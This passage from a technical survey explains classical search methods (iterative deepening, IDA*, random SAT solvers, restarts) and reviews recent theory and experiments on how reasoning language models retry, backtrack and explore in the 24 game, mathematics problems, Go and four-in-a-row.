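The repetition looks extravagant but costs little on a tree that branches widely. With ten children per state and a goal at depth 5, the program generates the 100,000 states at the bottom once, the 10,000 above them twice, and so on up to the ten at the top, which it generates five times:

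100,000 + 2 × 10,000 + 3 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 + 5 × 10 = 123,450.

A single pass over the same five levels generates 111,110 states, so starting again four times adds only 11%. Breadth-first search can generate more states than iterative deepening. In Tinelli's version, the program tests a state only when it removes that state from the queue. If the goal is the last state on the fifth level, the program has generated nearly a million states on the sixth by the time it tests the goal. Its total is 1,111,100, nine times as many as iterative deepening.

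Korf shows that with b children per state and a goal at depth d, iterative deepening visits fewer than b^d ÷ (1 − 1/b)² states in total, counting repeat visits. For a deep tree, that is b ÷ (b − 1) times as many as in a single pass, or twice as many when each state has two children. The method is a poor choice on a tree that hardly branches. If each state has only one child, reaching depth 100 takes 5,050 steps instead of 100. Burns and Ruml, in *Iterative-Deepening Search with On-line Tree Size Prediction*, make the same point about the version that uses cost limits, which performs well only if each round visits several times as many states as the one before.

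The early rounds fail Lu and colleagues' test of necessity, but with them the program doesn't have to store a whole level of the tree or guess the right depth in advance. In chess, the program can also use the results of each round to decide which moves to examine first in the next, and if it runs out of time, it can play the best move from the last complete round.

Korf tested A* and IDA* on 100 random starting positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. IDA* is a version of A* that replaces the queue with iterative deepening and limits each round by estimated total cost instead of depth. A* solved none of the puzzles because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 states. IDA* solved all 100, with solutions that averaged 53 moves. Its median run took 30 minutes at more than 1.5 million states a minute, so it generated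 over 45 million states, more than a thousand times as many as A* could store. IDA* could discard nearly all of them because it kept an exact copy of the current path and the current limit.

A chain of thought that goes back to the beginning and works through the same cases more deeply could be doing something similar. Confirming this would require checking that the second pass goes further than the first.

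### When random search wins

Some random searches far outperform systematic ones, and the best-known examples come from satisfiability (SAT). The solver must set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. There are 2^n possible assignments. In 3-SAT, each clause has three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one of them is correct.

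GSAT and WalkSAT, two programs from the 1990s, start with a random assignment and repair it one variable at a time. GSAT flips whichever variable leaves the most clauses satisfied. WalkSAT picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables, chosen either at random or because flipping it would break the fewest other clauses. Both restart from a new random assignment after a set number of flips. Neither keeps a visited set, so both can return to assignments they have already tried.

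Schöning's *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart* describes a still simpler method that has a mathematical guarantee. The method picks a failing clause, flips one of its variables at random, and starts again after 3n flips without success, where n is the number of variables. If a 3-SAT problem has a solution, the method finds it after about (4/3)^n runs on average. For 50 variables, that is about 1.8 million runs, or at most 265 million flips. At a million steps a second, the random search would take under five minutes on average, while listing all 2^50 assignments (about 1.1 quadrillion) would take about 36 years.

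Choosing the variable from a failed clause helps because all three of the clause's alternatives are wrong, so any solution must differ from the current assignment in at least one of those three variables. A random flip within the clause therefore corrects a mistake with probability at least 1/3. The advantage is greatest near the solution, where a walk that chooses from all the variables would almost always step away. If only one variable out of 50 is still wrong, that walk's next flip has a 1 in 50 chance of correcting it.

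*Note's on Schöning's Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2007) derives a first bound from this. If the starting assignment is wrong on u variables, the next u flips correct them all with probability at least (1/3)^u. Averaged over all possible starts, the chance of success is (2/3)^n, which means about 640 million runs for 50 variables. Allowing 3n flips lets the walk reverse wrong flips. This raises the chance of success from a start with u errors to roughly (1/2)^u and the average to about (3/4)^n, which gives the (4/3)^n runs. Much of the success comes from starts with fewer errors than usual, so it is better to abandon an unsuccessful walk and draw a new assignment.

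The SAT program works because it has three advantages that an aimless walk lacks. It stores only 50 truth values, but it stores them exactly, and each flip changes just one. Its checks are reliable, so it never overlooks a solution or accepts a false one. A failed check also narrows down where the mistake is, which biases the next step towards repair. A model that reasons in text can lose track of its state or misjudge a result, so it may have none of these advantages. Some problems also give little guidance on what to repair. In the 24 game, an attempt that comes to 19 doesn't show which number or operation to change.

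Like the forgetful guesser, the SAT methods can run forever if a formula has no solution. A long unsuccessful run is evidence that no solution exists, but proving it requires a complete method. According to Gomes, Selman and colleagues, the fastest complete SAT procedures of the time essentially performed a backtracking search through the assignments.

Randomness can speed up those procedures too, because their running times vary enormously. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) reports that these times can follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely long runs are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that half of a solver's runs finish in 4 steps, a quarter in 16, an eighth in 64, and so on. With ten such groups, the average is about 2,000 steps, and with twenty it is about two million, although half of the runs still take only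 4. A solver that gives up after 4 steps and restarts with new random choices needs two runs on average, or 8 steps.

In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) added a controlled amount of randomness to complete search procedures. They proved that this removes the heavy tail of long runs, and it made state-of-the-art procedures several orders of magnitude faster on hard real-world problems.

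Restarts help only if some runs are much shorter than others and a new run makes different choices. A fixed time limit makes the search incomplete, since a solver that stops every run after 4 steps can never finish a proof that takes 1,000. Raising the limit from one run to the next restores completeness, because the early runs take little time and eventually one run is long enough. Iterative deepening works for much the same reason.

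## When retrying within one chain of thought beats starting afresh

When a reasoning model writes "wait" and tries again, the failed attempt stays in its context, whereas a search program that restarts discards everything from the failed run. Keeping the failed attempt might help the model avoid the same mistake, or it might lead the model to repeat it. Wolf and colleagues work out mathematically when retrying within one chain of thought takes fewer attempts than starting afresh each time.

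### A theory of retrying

In the theory, a model makes an attempt in n steps, and the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Wolf and colleagues call the resulting distribution over whole attempts the prior, because it gives the probability of each path before the model has learned anything from failure. If a model stays on a correct path with probability 0.8 at every step, it completes 30 steps correctly about once in 800 independent attempts, and 60 steps about once in 650,000.

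After a failed attempt, the model reflects, meaning it flags one step as the place where the attempt went wrong. The earliest wrong step is the first one after which no continuation leads to a solution, even if the step itself contains no mistake. For example, if the numbers in the 24 game are 12, 13, 2 and 8, the step 13 + 12 = 25 is correct arithmetic but a wrong step, because no later steps can make 24. The theory assumes that once a wrong step has spoiled m attempts, the model flags that step rather than a later one with probability at least r each time it reflects.

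Each flag lowers the step's score by a fixed amount, η (eta):

new score = original score − η × number of flags.

A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so each flag multiplies the step's weight by e^(−η) relative to the alternatives. The scores of all other steps stay the same.

The theory also requires the model to have at least a small probability, γ (gamma), of choosing a correct next step from any state on a correct path. The model may resume from any earlier point in its text, but never from a point beyond a flagged step. The search stops when the model produces a correct solution, so the theory assumes that the model can recognise one.

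### Two forks worked by hand

The seven-state tree from earlier, in which the only goal, B1, lies below B, illustrates the rule. Suppose the model chooses the wrong branch, A, 90% of the time and picks evenly at the second fork. It then solves the problem in 5% of independent attempts.

Now suppose each flag halves a step's weight (an η of about 0.69), and the model flags A whenever an attempt that uses A fails.

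| Flags on A | Weight of A (B's is 1) | Chance of choosing B | Chance of reaching B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 31% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.125 | 47% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 64% | 32% |

If an attempt reaches B2, the model flags B2, which raises the chance that it chooses B1 at the second fork from 1/2 to 2/3. With both kinds of flag, the model needs 4.9 attempts on average instead of 20.

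Suppose instead that the model always flags the last step of a failed attempt, so it flags A1 after trying A and A1, and A2 after trying A and A2. These flags only change how it chooses between A1 and A2, neither of which works, and it still chooses A 90% of the time. The average falls only to 17 attempts, and that reduction comes entirely from flags on B2.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this failure in their Proposition 4.1. It applies when the model flags only steps in the second half of a path until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, and every wrong state in the first half has at least two next steps. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct first step does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) failed attempts, where n is the depth. That is about 33,000 attempts at a depth of 30 and more than a billion at a depth of 60. The bound is this large because each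 failure removes at most one of the late steps, and their number grows exponentially with depth.

According to Wolf and colleagues' Proposition 4.2, the model lowers its chance of success if it raises the score of a wrong step because the step looks promising. In the small tree, doubling A's weight cuts the chance of reaching B1 from 5% to 2.6%. The researchers conclude that ruling out wrong steps is much safer than reinforcing steps that seem right.

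Wrongly halving the weight of B does the same damage as wrongly doubling the weight of A, since only the ratio matters, so criticism is safer than praise only if it is more reliable. That is plausible, because a failed attempt proves that at least one of its steps was wrong, whereas a step that looks promising may still not lead to a solution.

### From exponential to polynomial

The main result, Theorem 4.3, covers a model that can find the earliest wrong step at least some of the time. A tree with two moves per state and a single solution 30 moves deep has more than a billion end states, but only 30 places where an attempt can leave the correct path. Once the model has flagged the wrong turn at each of these places often enough, only the correct path still has a substantial probability. The model doesn't have to examine what lies beyond a wrong turn, because flagging that turn also makes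 everything below it less likely.

With at most W possible next steps at each state, there are at most nW such wrong turns. If δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of failure, the number of attempts required is at most on the order of

nW × m + (nW ÷ rη) × log(1/γ) + (1 ÷ r²) × log(1/δ),

leaving out some slowly growing logarithmic factors. The first term covers failures that occur before the model has seen each mistake often enough to identify it. The second covers the flags needed to suppress all the wrong turns, and the third allows for bad luck. Depth enters as a multiplier and not as an exponent.

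The proof also gives constants, so the bound can be calculated. With three equally likely moves per state, flags that always mark the earliest wrong step, an η of 0.5 and a 90% chance of success, it is about 6,300 attempts at a depth of 30 and 13,600 at a depth of 60. Independent attempts would need an average of 3^30, or about 206 trillion, at a depth of 30. But at a depth of 3, the bound is about 470 attempts for a tree with only 27 paths, so it isn't useful for a problem as shallow as the 24 game. Even at a depth of 30, 6,300 full-length attempts at ten tokens a step would take 1.9 million tokens, nearly 30 times the longer limit in DeepSeek's training. The actual number of attempts could be far lower, since the bound is a worst-case guarantee.

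The model's flags can be somewhat imprecise. If it wrongly flags each correct step at most d times, the bound grows in proportion to d. Late flags raise the bound more steeply. With three moves per state, the main term is multiplied by 4 if flags may come one step late, by 13 if they may come two steps late, and by 364 if they may come five steps late. This version of the theorem also requires the model to flag a wrong step once it has ruled out every continuation of that step, just as a depth-first program backs up from a state after exhausting its moves.

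The bound also grows with the number of correct solutions, which seems backwards. The proof bounds how long the model takes to suppress every wrong turn off every correct path, although a solver needs to complete only one of them.

### Could training produce this rule?

Wolf and colleagues argue that it could, using a simplified picture of reinforcement learning in which each stage of training adds one more attempt to the chain. If a flag is right with probability r, the best policy for the next attempt is to lower the flagged step's score by ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a model's flags are right 80% of the time, it should divide the odds of a flagged step by four, and if they are right half the time, it should ignore them. Wolf and colleagues derive the best policy but don't show that an actual training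 run would produce it.

They also prove that the guarantee extends to a model that imitates transcripts of an efficient search closely enough. As stated, the condition for "closely enough" limits the model's total prediction error, including the part caused by the search's random choices, so only an almost deterministic search could satisfy it. The proof needs a limit only on the error beyond that unavoidable part, so the flaw looks fixable.

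### Removing the failed branches

A year earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, had obtained a similar gain without leaving failed attempts in the context. Their proposed system, the Diligent Learner, runs an explicit depth-first search. At each point, the model writes a new step, a final answer, or a command to backtrack to a numbered earlier step. After the model backtracks, the context contains only the path from the problem to that step.

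They illustrate this with a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². The solver first compares the sizes of the two sides, gets stuck, and backtracks to the problem statement. It then decides to compare remainders. Dividing by 2 gives no contradiction, so it goes back only as far as the choice of divisor and tries 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so a² + b² is a multiple of 3 only if both a and b are, which the problem rules out.

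The first backtrack skips several steps because the solver has realized that its whole approach was wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the ability to jump back this way essential. They construct a problem on which the depth-first version of *Tree of Thoughts* must visit exponentially many states because it always backtracks to the parent state. They also argue that breadth-first search, Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning with unguided exploration can require exponential effort before receiving a useful signal.

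Another of their constructions shows why discovering an error late need not be a problem. A solver must find the route with the lowest total weight through a network with two rows, and only one of the two entrances is right. The right one depends on so many details of the network that ordinary training can't teach the model to predict it. After choosing an entrance, the solver can easily follow the zero-weight connections, but it learns whether it is in the right row only when it reaches the far end. A model can still easily learn to go back and take the other entrance. Wolf and colleagues' model also reflects only after a complete attempt. In both theories, the solver can notice a failure late as long as it identifies the step that caused it.

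Their main guarantee depends on γ, the chance of proposing a correct next step. For a γ of 1/3, a depth limit of 30 and a 90% chance of success, it allows 22 tries at each state and at most 609 backtracks in total. It also requires the model to backtrack to exactly the right step in all but about one case in 7,200. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the model can backtrack too little more often than that, because it will fail again and can then go back further, so a fixed rate of such errors adds only a constant factor. Going back too far must remain rare, because it discards correct work.

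Since the context contains no record of failed branches, the model can propose the same bad step again, which is the drawback of forgetting described in the previous section. Suppose a fork has one right step, which the model picks with 1% probability, and one wrong step, which it picks with 99% probability. A model that forgets needs 100 tries on average to choose correctly. If a flag halves the wrong step's weight after each failure, the right step becomes more likely than the wrong one after seven failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this drawback because they train the model on paths without failed branches, so a context full of failures would be unlike its training data.

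They leave testing on natural problems to others. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a task in which a model reconstructs a logic circuit step by step. In small models, γ fell increasingly fast with depth, while frontier models were partly robust. A falling γ weakens both guarantees, but it hurts the Diligent Learner more, because its number of tries grows with 1/γ rather than with the logarithm of 1/γ.

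### Tests on small models

Wolf and colleagues first simulated their rule on random trees with three moves per state and an η of 0.5. The number of independent attempts grew exponentially with depth, while the number with early flags grew much more slowly. When they restricted the flags to the second half of the path, the exponential growth returned. The simulation implements the assumptions directly, so it tests the mathematics, not the behaviour of language models.

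One experiment tested whether Qwen-3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could locate errors in chains of arithmetic and solutions of linear equations. Each contained one wrong calculation, followed by correct steps that carried the error forward. The model often named the right step, and in the few cases where it missed, it named a later one. This is encouraging, but the task is easier than the one the theory requires, because the model knew that there was an error and could find it by redoing the calculations. In the 24 game, 13 + 12 = 25 can be a wrong step even though the sum is correct, so redoing the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

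Next they tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. They cut off each reasoning trace about every thousand tokens, made the model answer immediately, and measured how often it was right in 100 tries. In traces that ended successfully, this success rate tended to climb in several stages, with some reversals. In failed traces it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections changed the rate very little, some reduced it, and a few increased it greatly. A 7-billion-parameter version behaved similarly but had more large gains.

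These curves fit the theory, but also many others. A trace that ends in the right answer must have a high success rate near the end, however the model got there. The stepwise gains are better evidence, since a model that guessed blindly until it hit the answer would show a single jump. But they don't show that the model had made any particular wrong step less likely.

In a further experiment, Wolf and colleagues had the model answer, reflect after the word "Wait", and answer again. Some success rates rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while others stayed the same or fell. The model could also reason afresh during each reflection, so the improvements may not have come from finding errors.

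The least favourable results concern reasoning loops. Wolf and colleagues examined AIME traces that failed to reach a correct answer and counted those in which the model repeatedly resumed from a point it had already found to be wrong. They tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the few most likely tokens.

| Size of distilled model | Failed traces with a loop, greedy decoding | Failed traces with a loop, nucleus sampling |
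|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

The theorem assumes that this behaviour never happens. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption an idealisation that isolates the conditions for efficient search. The guarantee therefore can't apply to a large share of the failures in their data. Loops were less common in the larger models, but all three models are small and learned from R1's outputs rather than through reinforcement learning. The figures also don't show that loops caused the failures, because Wolf and colleagues don't report how often successful traces loop, and a trace that never finds the answer has more time to start looping. *ARBOR* (2026) found that repetition harmed the answer less than the other reasoning failures it studied.

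### When the failed attempt pulls the model back

The theory assumes that writing down a wrong step has no effect on the model until it flags that step, and that flagging a step always makes it less likely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on both assumptions. They showed 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told the models to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy fell sharply on the 24 game, where they used 653 puzzles that the best open models solved only some of the time.

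| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 77% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 78% | 42% | 39% |
| Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 80% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 78% | 43% | 25% |

The new solutions also resembled the wrong drafts in structure. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the prompt explicitly labelled the draft as wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving.

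If writing down a wrong step makes that step more likely, it acts like the misplaced praise in Proposition 4.2, and a flag helps only if it outweighs this effect. However, the drafts differed from the theory's failed attempts because the models were told that a draft was wrong but not where. The effect also varied. When Nemotron correctly recognised a draft as wrong, it recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Cheng and colleagues tested only on competition mathematics, lost at most about six percentage points and often almost nothing.

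Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, came closer to comparing the two theories. They took mathematics traces that ended in a wrong answer, found a branch the model had abandoned, and let the model continue from that point with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary.

| Model and branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
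| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 21% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 17% | 27% | 25% |

Deletion helped in all four cases, as the Diligent Learner's design would suggest. Part of the gain may come from using only traces that had gone on to fail, since removing almost any late stretch might have improved their chances. Deleting an equally long stretch of sound reasoning would have been a useful comparison. The summary results are more informative. If knowing about a failure helped the model avoid it, a summary should have beaten deletion, but it never did. For R1, the difference was small enough to be chance.

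Clearing the context can also do harm. In *AhaPro* (2026), which uses picture puzzles, removing the earlier reasoning made two recent Qwen models less likely to repeat a wrong answer, by 32 and 39 percentage points. But they found the right answer only slightly more often, and made more errors on puzzles they had previously answered correctly. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) treats an agent's retries as simply more error-prone while the failed attempt remains in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that call software tools, traces the harm to the wording of the failed call, not the error message, and points out that clearing everything also discards the diagnosis. It proposes blocking the model from writing the exact call that failed. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, this makes η infinite for one string, but a reworded version of the same mistake would not be blocked.

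### Doing without a visited set

A flag on an early step can replace a very large visited set. In the 24 game, a flag on 13 + 12 would cover all 108 continuations of that move. The model would only need to avoid the move, instead of remembering every continuation and noticing when it was about to repeat one.

But the model first has to discover that the opening is hopeless. A wrong total doesn't show which move was bad, so without a general argument against {2, 8, 25}, the model can rule it out only by working through every continuation. It therefore still needs an orderly enumeration and a reliable way to tell which continuations it has finished. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², by contrast, the solver can see why comparing sizes will never work and drop that approach after one failure. Retrying in context can therefore help most when the model can tell why an attempt failed.

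Even then, finding the earliest wrong step helps only if it changes what the model does next. A model that writes "this approach can't work" and returns to the same approach a page later has gained nothing. Wolf and colleagues measured whether a model could locate errors and, separately, how its success rate changed along a trace. A direct test would estimate η for a real model by comparing how likely the model is to take a particular step before and after flagging it as wrong. If η were zero or negative, the model would do better to delete the failed attempt or start afresh.

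## Search trees reconstructed from games and number puzzles

A researcher has to identify the branches of a model's search before checking whether the model returned to one it had already ruled out. A search program stores its tree, but a reasoning model writes prose, where it may mention a move, drop it halfway and later return to it as "the other option". Three studies therefore use a second language model to read the chain of thought and reconstruct the tree. *ReJump* does this for the 24 game and mathematics problems, *TsuGO* for Go problems, and *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) for the board game four-in-a-row.

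### How a second model draws the tree

*ReJump*, which appeared in December 2025, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in two passes. In the first pass, Gemini lists the partial solutions in the trace and links each one to the partial solution it builds on. In the second, it records the order in which the reasoning model visited them and labels each transition as a calculation, a check or a backtrack. The labels are needed because, as *ReJump* points out, a model that returns to an earlier partial solution may be verifying it, starting a new branch from it, or repeating it after forgetting the first visit.

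For four-in-a-row, GPT-5 lists every first move that the reasoning model considered, the replies it expected to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler program that collected every coordinate in the text. It found 18 coordinates per trace, whereas a human reader found about six moves under consideration. The program overcounted because models also use coordinates to describe pieces already on the board.

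All three studies had people check the trees.

| Study | Model that draws the tree | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReJump*, 24 game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 traces composed to match known trees | average similarity 0.94 |
| *ReJump*, mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | trees from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 80–81% of trees correct |
| *TsuGO* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 responses | 93–98%, depending on the feature |
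| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 140 traces | average similarity 0.96, with 75% of trees identical |

The number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other is divided by the size of the larger tree, and similarity is 1 minus the result. The typical faulty four-in-a-row tree differed from the human one by a single node. These trees are accurate enough for averages such as depth, but a single misplaced node can create or hide a revisit. For 89% of its 82 test traces, *ReJump* correctly judged whether the model had repeated itself, so small differences between models on that measure mean little.

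The test traces were also easier to read than real ones, because Gemini had written them from the trees and people had corrected the results. In one real trace, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus had to make 24 from 2, 8, 10 and 10, but most of the text was about how to format the answer. The tree for that trace includes only the model's few attempts at the puzzle.

### Jumps, repeats and overthinking in the 24 game

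Suppose a model working on 12, 13, 2 and 8 makes these four attempts:

1. 13 + 12 + 8 + 2 = 35
2. 13 + 12 + 8 − 2 = 31
3. (13 − 12 + 2) × 8 = 24
4. 13 + 12 + 8 + 2 = 35

Each attempt ends at a leaf of the tree, three moves below the start. *ReJump* defines jump distance as the number of links between the leaves of successive attempts, averaged over the trace. Attempts 1 and 2 share their first two moves, so the path between their leaves goes up one link and down one, a distance of 2. Attempts 2 and 3 share only the starting state, so the path goes up three links and down three, a distance of 6. The last jump is also 6, so the average is 4.7.

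The overthinking rate is the share of attempts that come after the first correct one, which here is one in four. The forgetting rate is the share of a model's traces in which it calculates the same leaf more than once. This trace would count as forgetting, but not if the model had gone back to 35 only to check it.

A high forgetting rate can simply reflect long traces. If each new attempt has a 2% chance of repeating an earlier one, a model will repeat itself in 8% of traces with five attempts and in 44% of traces with thirty. The measure also misses some repetition, because it counts only repeated leaves. A model could calculate 13 + 12 ten times and finish differently each time without counting as forgetful.

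*ReJump* applies these measures to five reasoning models on the 24 game and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It charts the results and compares the models in words.

| Model | Accuracy, 24 game | Accuracy, MATH-500 | How it explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 86% | widely, with many attempts and long jumps |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta (xAI) | 97% | 83% | more narrowly than R1, but with more of its attempts correct |
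| QwQ-32B | 81% | 79% | less widely than R1, and with fewer attempts correct than Grok |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76% | 51% | narrowly, with a low success rate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 63% | least of all, with little checking |

All five models showed both overthinking and forgetting. R1 and Grok reached similar accuracy in different ways, which final answers alone would not have revealed. Claude's result is mostly due to its token limit. To save money, the researchers limited its reasoning to 1,048 tokens, which left little room to explore. When they raised the limit to 10,000, it solved every puzzle in the 24 game.

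The models made more attempts and longer jumps on the 24 game than on MATH-500, where they checked their work more and a larger share of their attempts succeeded. *ReJump* also trained a classifier on these measures to predict whether an answer was right. For MATH-500, the classifier relied almost entirely on the success rate of the attempts, as expected, since a trace without a correct attempt will rarely end in a correct answer. For the 24 game, the most useful measure was jump distance, which can be measured without knowing the answer.

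The researchers also used jump distance to choose among three responses to the same puzzle. Picking the response with the longest jump distance, instead of taking a majority vote, raised accuracy from 77% to 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B.

But a long jump distance is not a sign of systematic search. A depth-first search through all 3,888 sequences of the 24 game has an average jump distance of only 2.4, because it moves mostly between neighbouring leaves. A guesser that picks sequences at random averages 5.9, close to the maximum of 6. So the models did better on this puzzle when their traces looked less like depth-first search.

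This makes sense for a puzzle that often has several solutions. A model that drops a hopeless opening like 13 + 12 after one or two failures will often find a solution sooner than a search that has to try every continuation of it first.

In Sudoku and in logic puzzles about who lives in which house, responses with shorter jumps were more often correct. Choosing the Grok response with the shortest jump distance raised accuracy from 91% to 96% on a simplified Sudoku and from 31% to 38% on the logic puzzles. The average distance in the chosen Sudoku traces was 0.71. Two different leaves are always at least two links apart, so in most of the chosen Sudoku traces the model must have made a single attempt or repeated the same one.

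### What reasoning training changed

*ReJump* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary language models they came from, this time without random sampling. On the 24 game, accuracy rose from 73% for DeepSeek-V3 to 98% for R1, and from 42% for Qwen2.5-32B to 89% for QwQ-32B. Each attempt by a reasoning model was about as likely to succeed as one by an ordinary model, but the reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones. They also showed more verification, overthinking and forgetting.

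These results fit both sides of the dispute about wandering. Training made the models explore more alternatives, as DeepSeek's researchers say, but it didn't make each attempt better, and the models repeated themselves more. Some of the extra repetition would occur just because the models made more attempts.

*ReJump* also examined checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Models trained on tasks that require exploration explored more as training went on, so the reward seems to have strengthened the behaviors that suited the task. The jump distances show that, for the 24 game, those behaviors need not include moving through the tree in an orderly way.

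### Effort on the right branch in Go

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. *TsuGO* (August 2026) tests models on 600 of these problems, split equally among easy, medium and hard. The main line of the solution averages about three moves in the easy problems and twelve in the hard ones. In one version, the model chooses from four first moves, with the wrong ones close to the right one on the board, and in the other it has to find the move without being given options. Only the first move counts towards accuracy.

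To measure how a model divided its effort, *TsuGO* calculates a search-efficiency score from the tree:

score = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)].

W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model examined the correct move first and 0 if it didn't. R is the number of candidates before the correct move divided by the total number of candidates, or 1 if the correct move never appeared. Suppose a model considers four first moves, the correct move is the second one it examines, and 40% of its tree lies under that move. Then W is 0.6, F is 0 and R is 0.25, so the score is 100 × (0.2 + 0 + 0.15) = 35.

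For comparison, the study includes a Monte Carlo tree search with no knowledge of good moves and KataGo, a strong Go program that guides its search with a neural network. Each program was limited to 200 rounds per problem. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the search-efficiency score.

| System | Options given | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | four | 52 / 40 | 28 / 32 | 34 / 33 |
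| | none | 28 / 26 | 11 / 12 | 4 / 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | four | 80 / 47 | 40 / 37 | 33 / 37 |
| | none | 65 / 47 | 21 / 16 | 19 / 15 |
| Unguided tree search | four | 33 / 36 | 32 / 35 | 22 / 31 |
| | none | 5 / 13 | 1 / 14 | 1 / 13 |
| KataGo | four | 97 / 97 | 75 / 74 | 58 / 57 |
| | none | 49 / 53 | 46 / 48 | 43 / 42 |

A model that tried four options in random order and divided its effort equally among them would average a score of 32.5. Kimi's scores on the medium and hard problems are almost exactly that, and its accuracy is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. In its long traces on these problems, Kimi hardly favoured the right branch.

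*TsuGO* concludes that most of the models behave more like unguided search than like KataGo. In one clear exception, Gemini solved 65% of the easy problems without options, while KataGo solved 49%. KataGo may have done poorly there because it could play anywhere on the board and was trying to win the whole game, where a move elsewhere can be worth more than one small group.

### How much of the link to accuracy is automatic?

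Across the language models, the search-efficiency score correlated with accuracy at 0.91. The correlation stayed between 0.87 and 0.92 with other weights in the formula, which *TsuGO* presents as a sign that the score is robust.

However, all three parts of the formula use the correct answer. A model that never mentions the correct move scores 0 and will almost certainly get the problem wrong, while one that remembers the solution and looks at nothing else scores 100 without searching. KataGo's score and accuracy overlap nearly completely, because its answer is the move it visited most and half of its score is the share of visits that went to the correct move. The two never differ by more than five points. Changing the weights can't remove this overlap. A more convincing test would predict accuracy from features that don't depend on the correct answer, such as the number of candidates or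 how often the model switched between them.

The score can also be misleading when used to compare different kinds of search. On medium and hard problems without options, unguided search scores higher than Kimi but finds the right move far less often. Nearly all of unguided search's score comes from the last term, which rewards ranking the correct move above the middle of a long list, even if the search devotes almost no effort to that move.

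The scores for closed models have another problem. Google shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so *TsuGO* built Gemini's trees from texts of 600 to 900 tokens, while Kimi's full traces ran to 21,000 to 32,000. A summary will probably leave out many dead ends, which would raise the score. On problems without options, Gemini's trees contain about two first moves and Kimi's six to eight, but there is no way to tell how much of this difference is due to summarising. The summarising does not affect Gemini's accuracy.

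The researchers' review of wrong answers is better evidence about wandering than the score. The most common faults included never examining the correct move (omission) and spreading effort across many plausible moves without settling on one. Models also accepted lines that a stronger reply would have refuted, or abandoned lines that still worked. In some traces they lost track of which stones were on the board (drift), so all their later analysis was of the wrong position.

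### Shallow trees in four-in-a-row

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose it because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess or Go. They had 27 models play 1,404 games, and analysed the 14 models whose full chains of thought they could read. This gave them 9,696 traces, one for each turn.

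They measured depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. For each model, they averaged the length of the longest line in each trace. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across the models, so a typical longest line ended before the model's own second move. In the 140 traces that a person also read, the models considered 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so they must have judged at least three-quarters of those first moves without writing down any reply.

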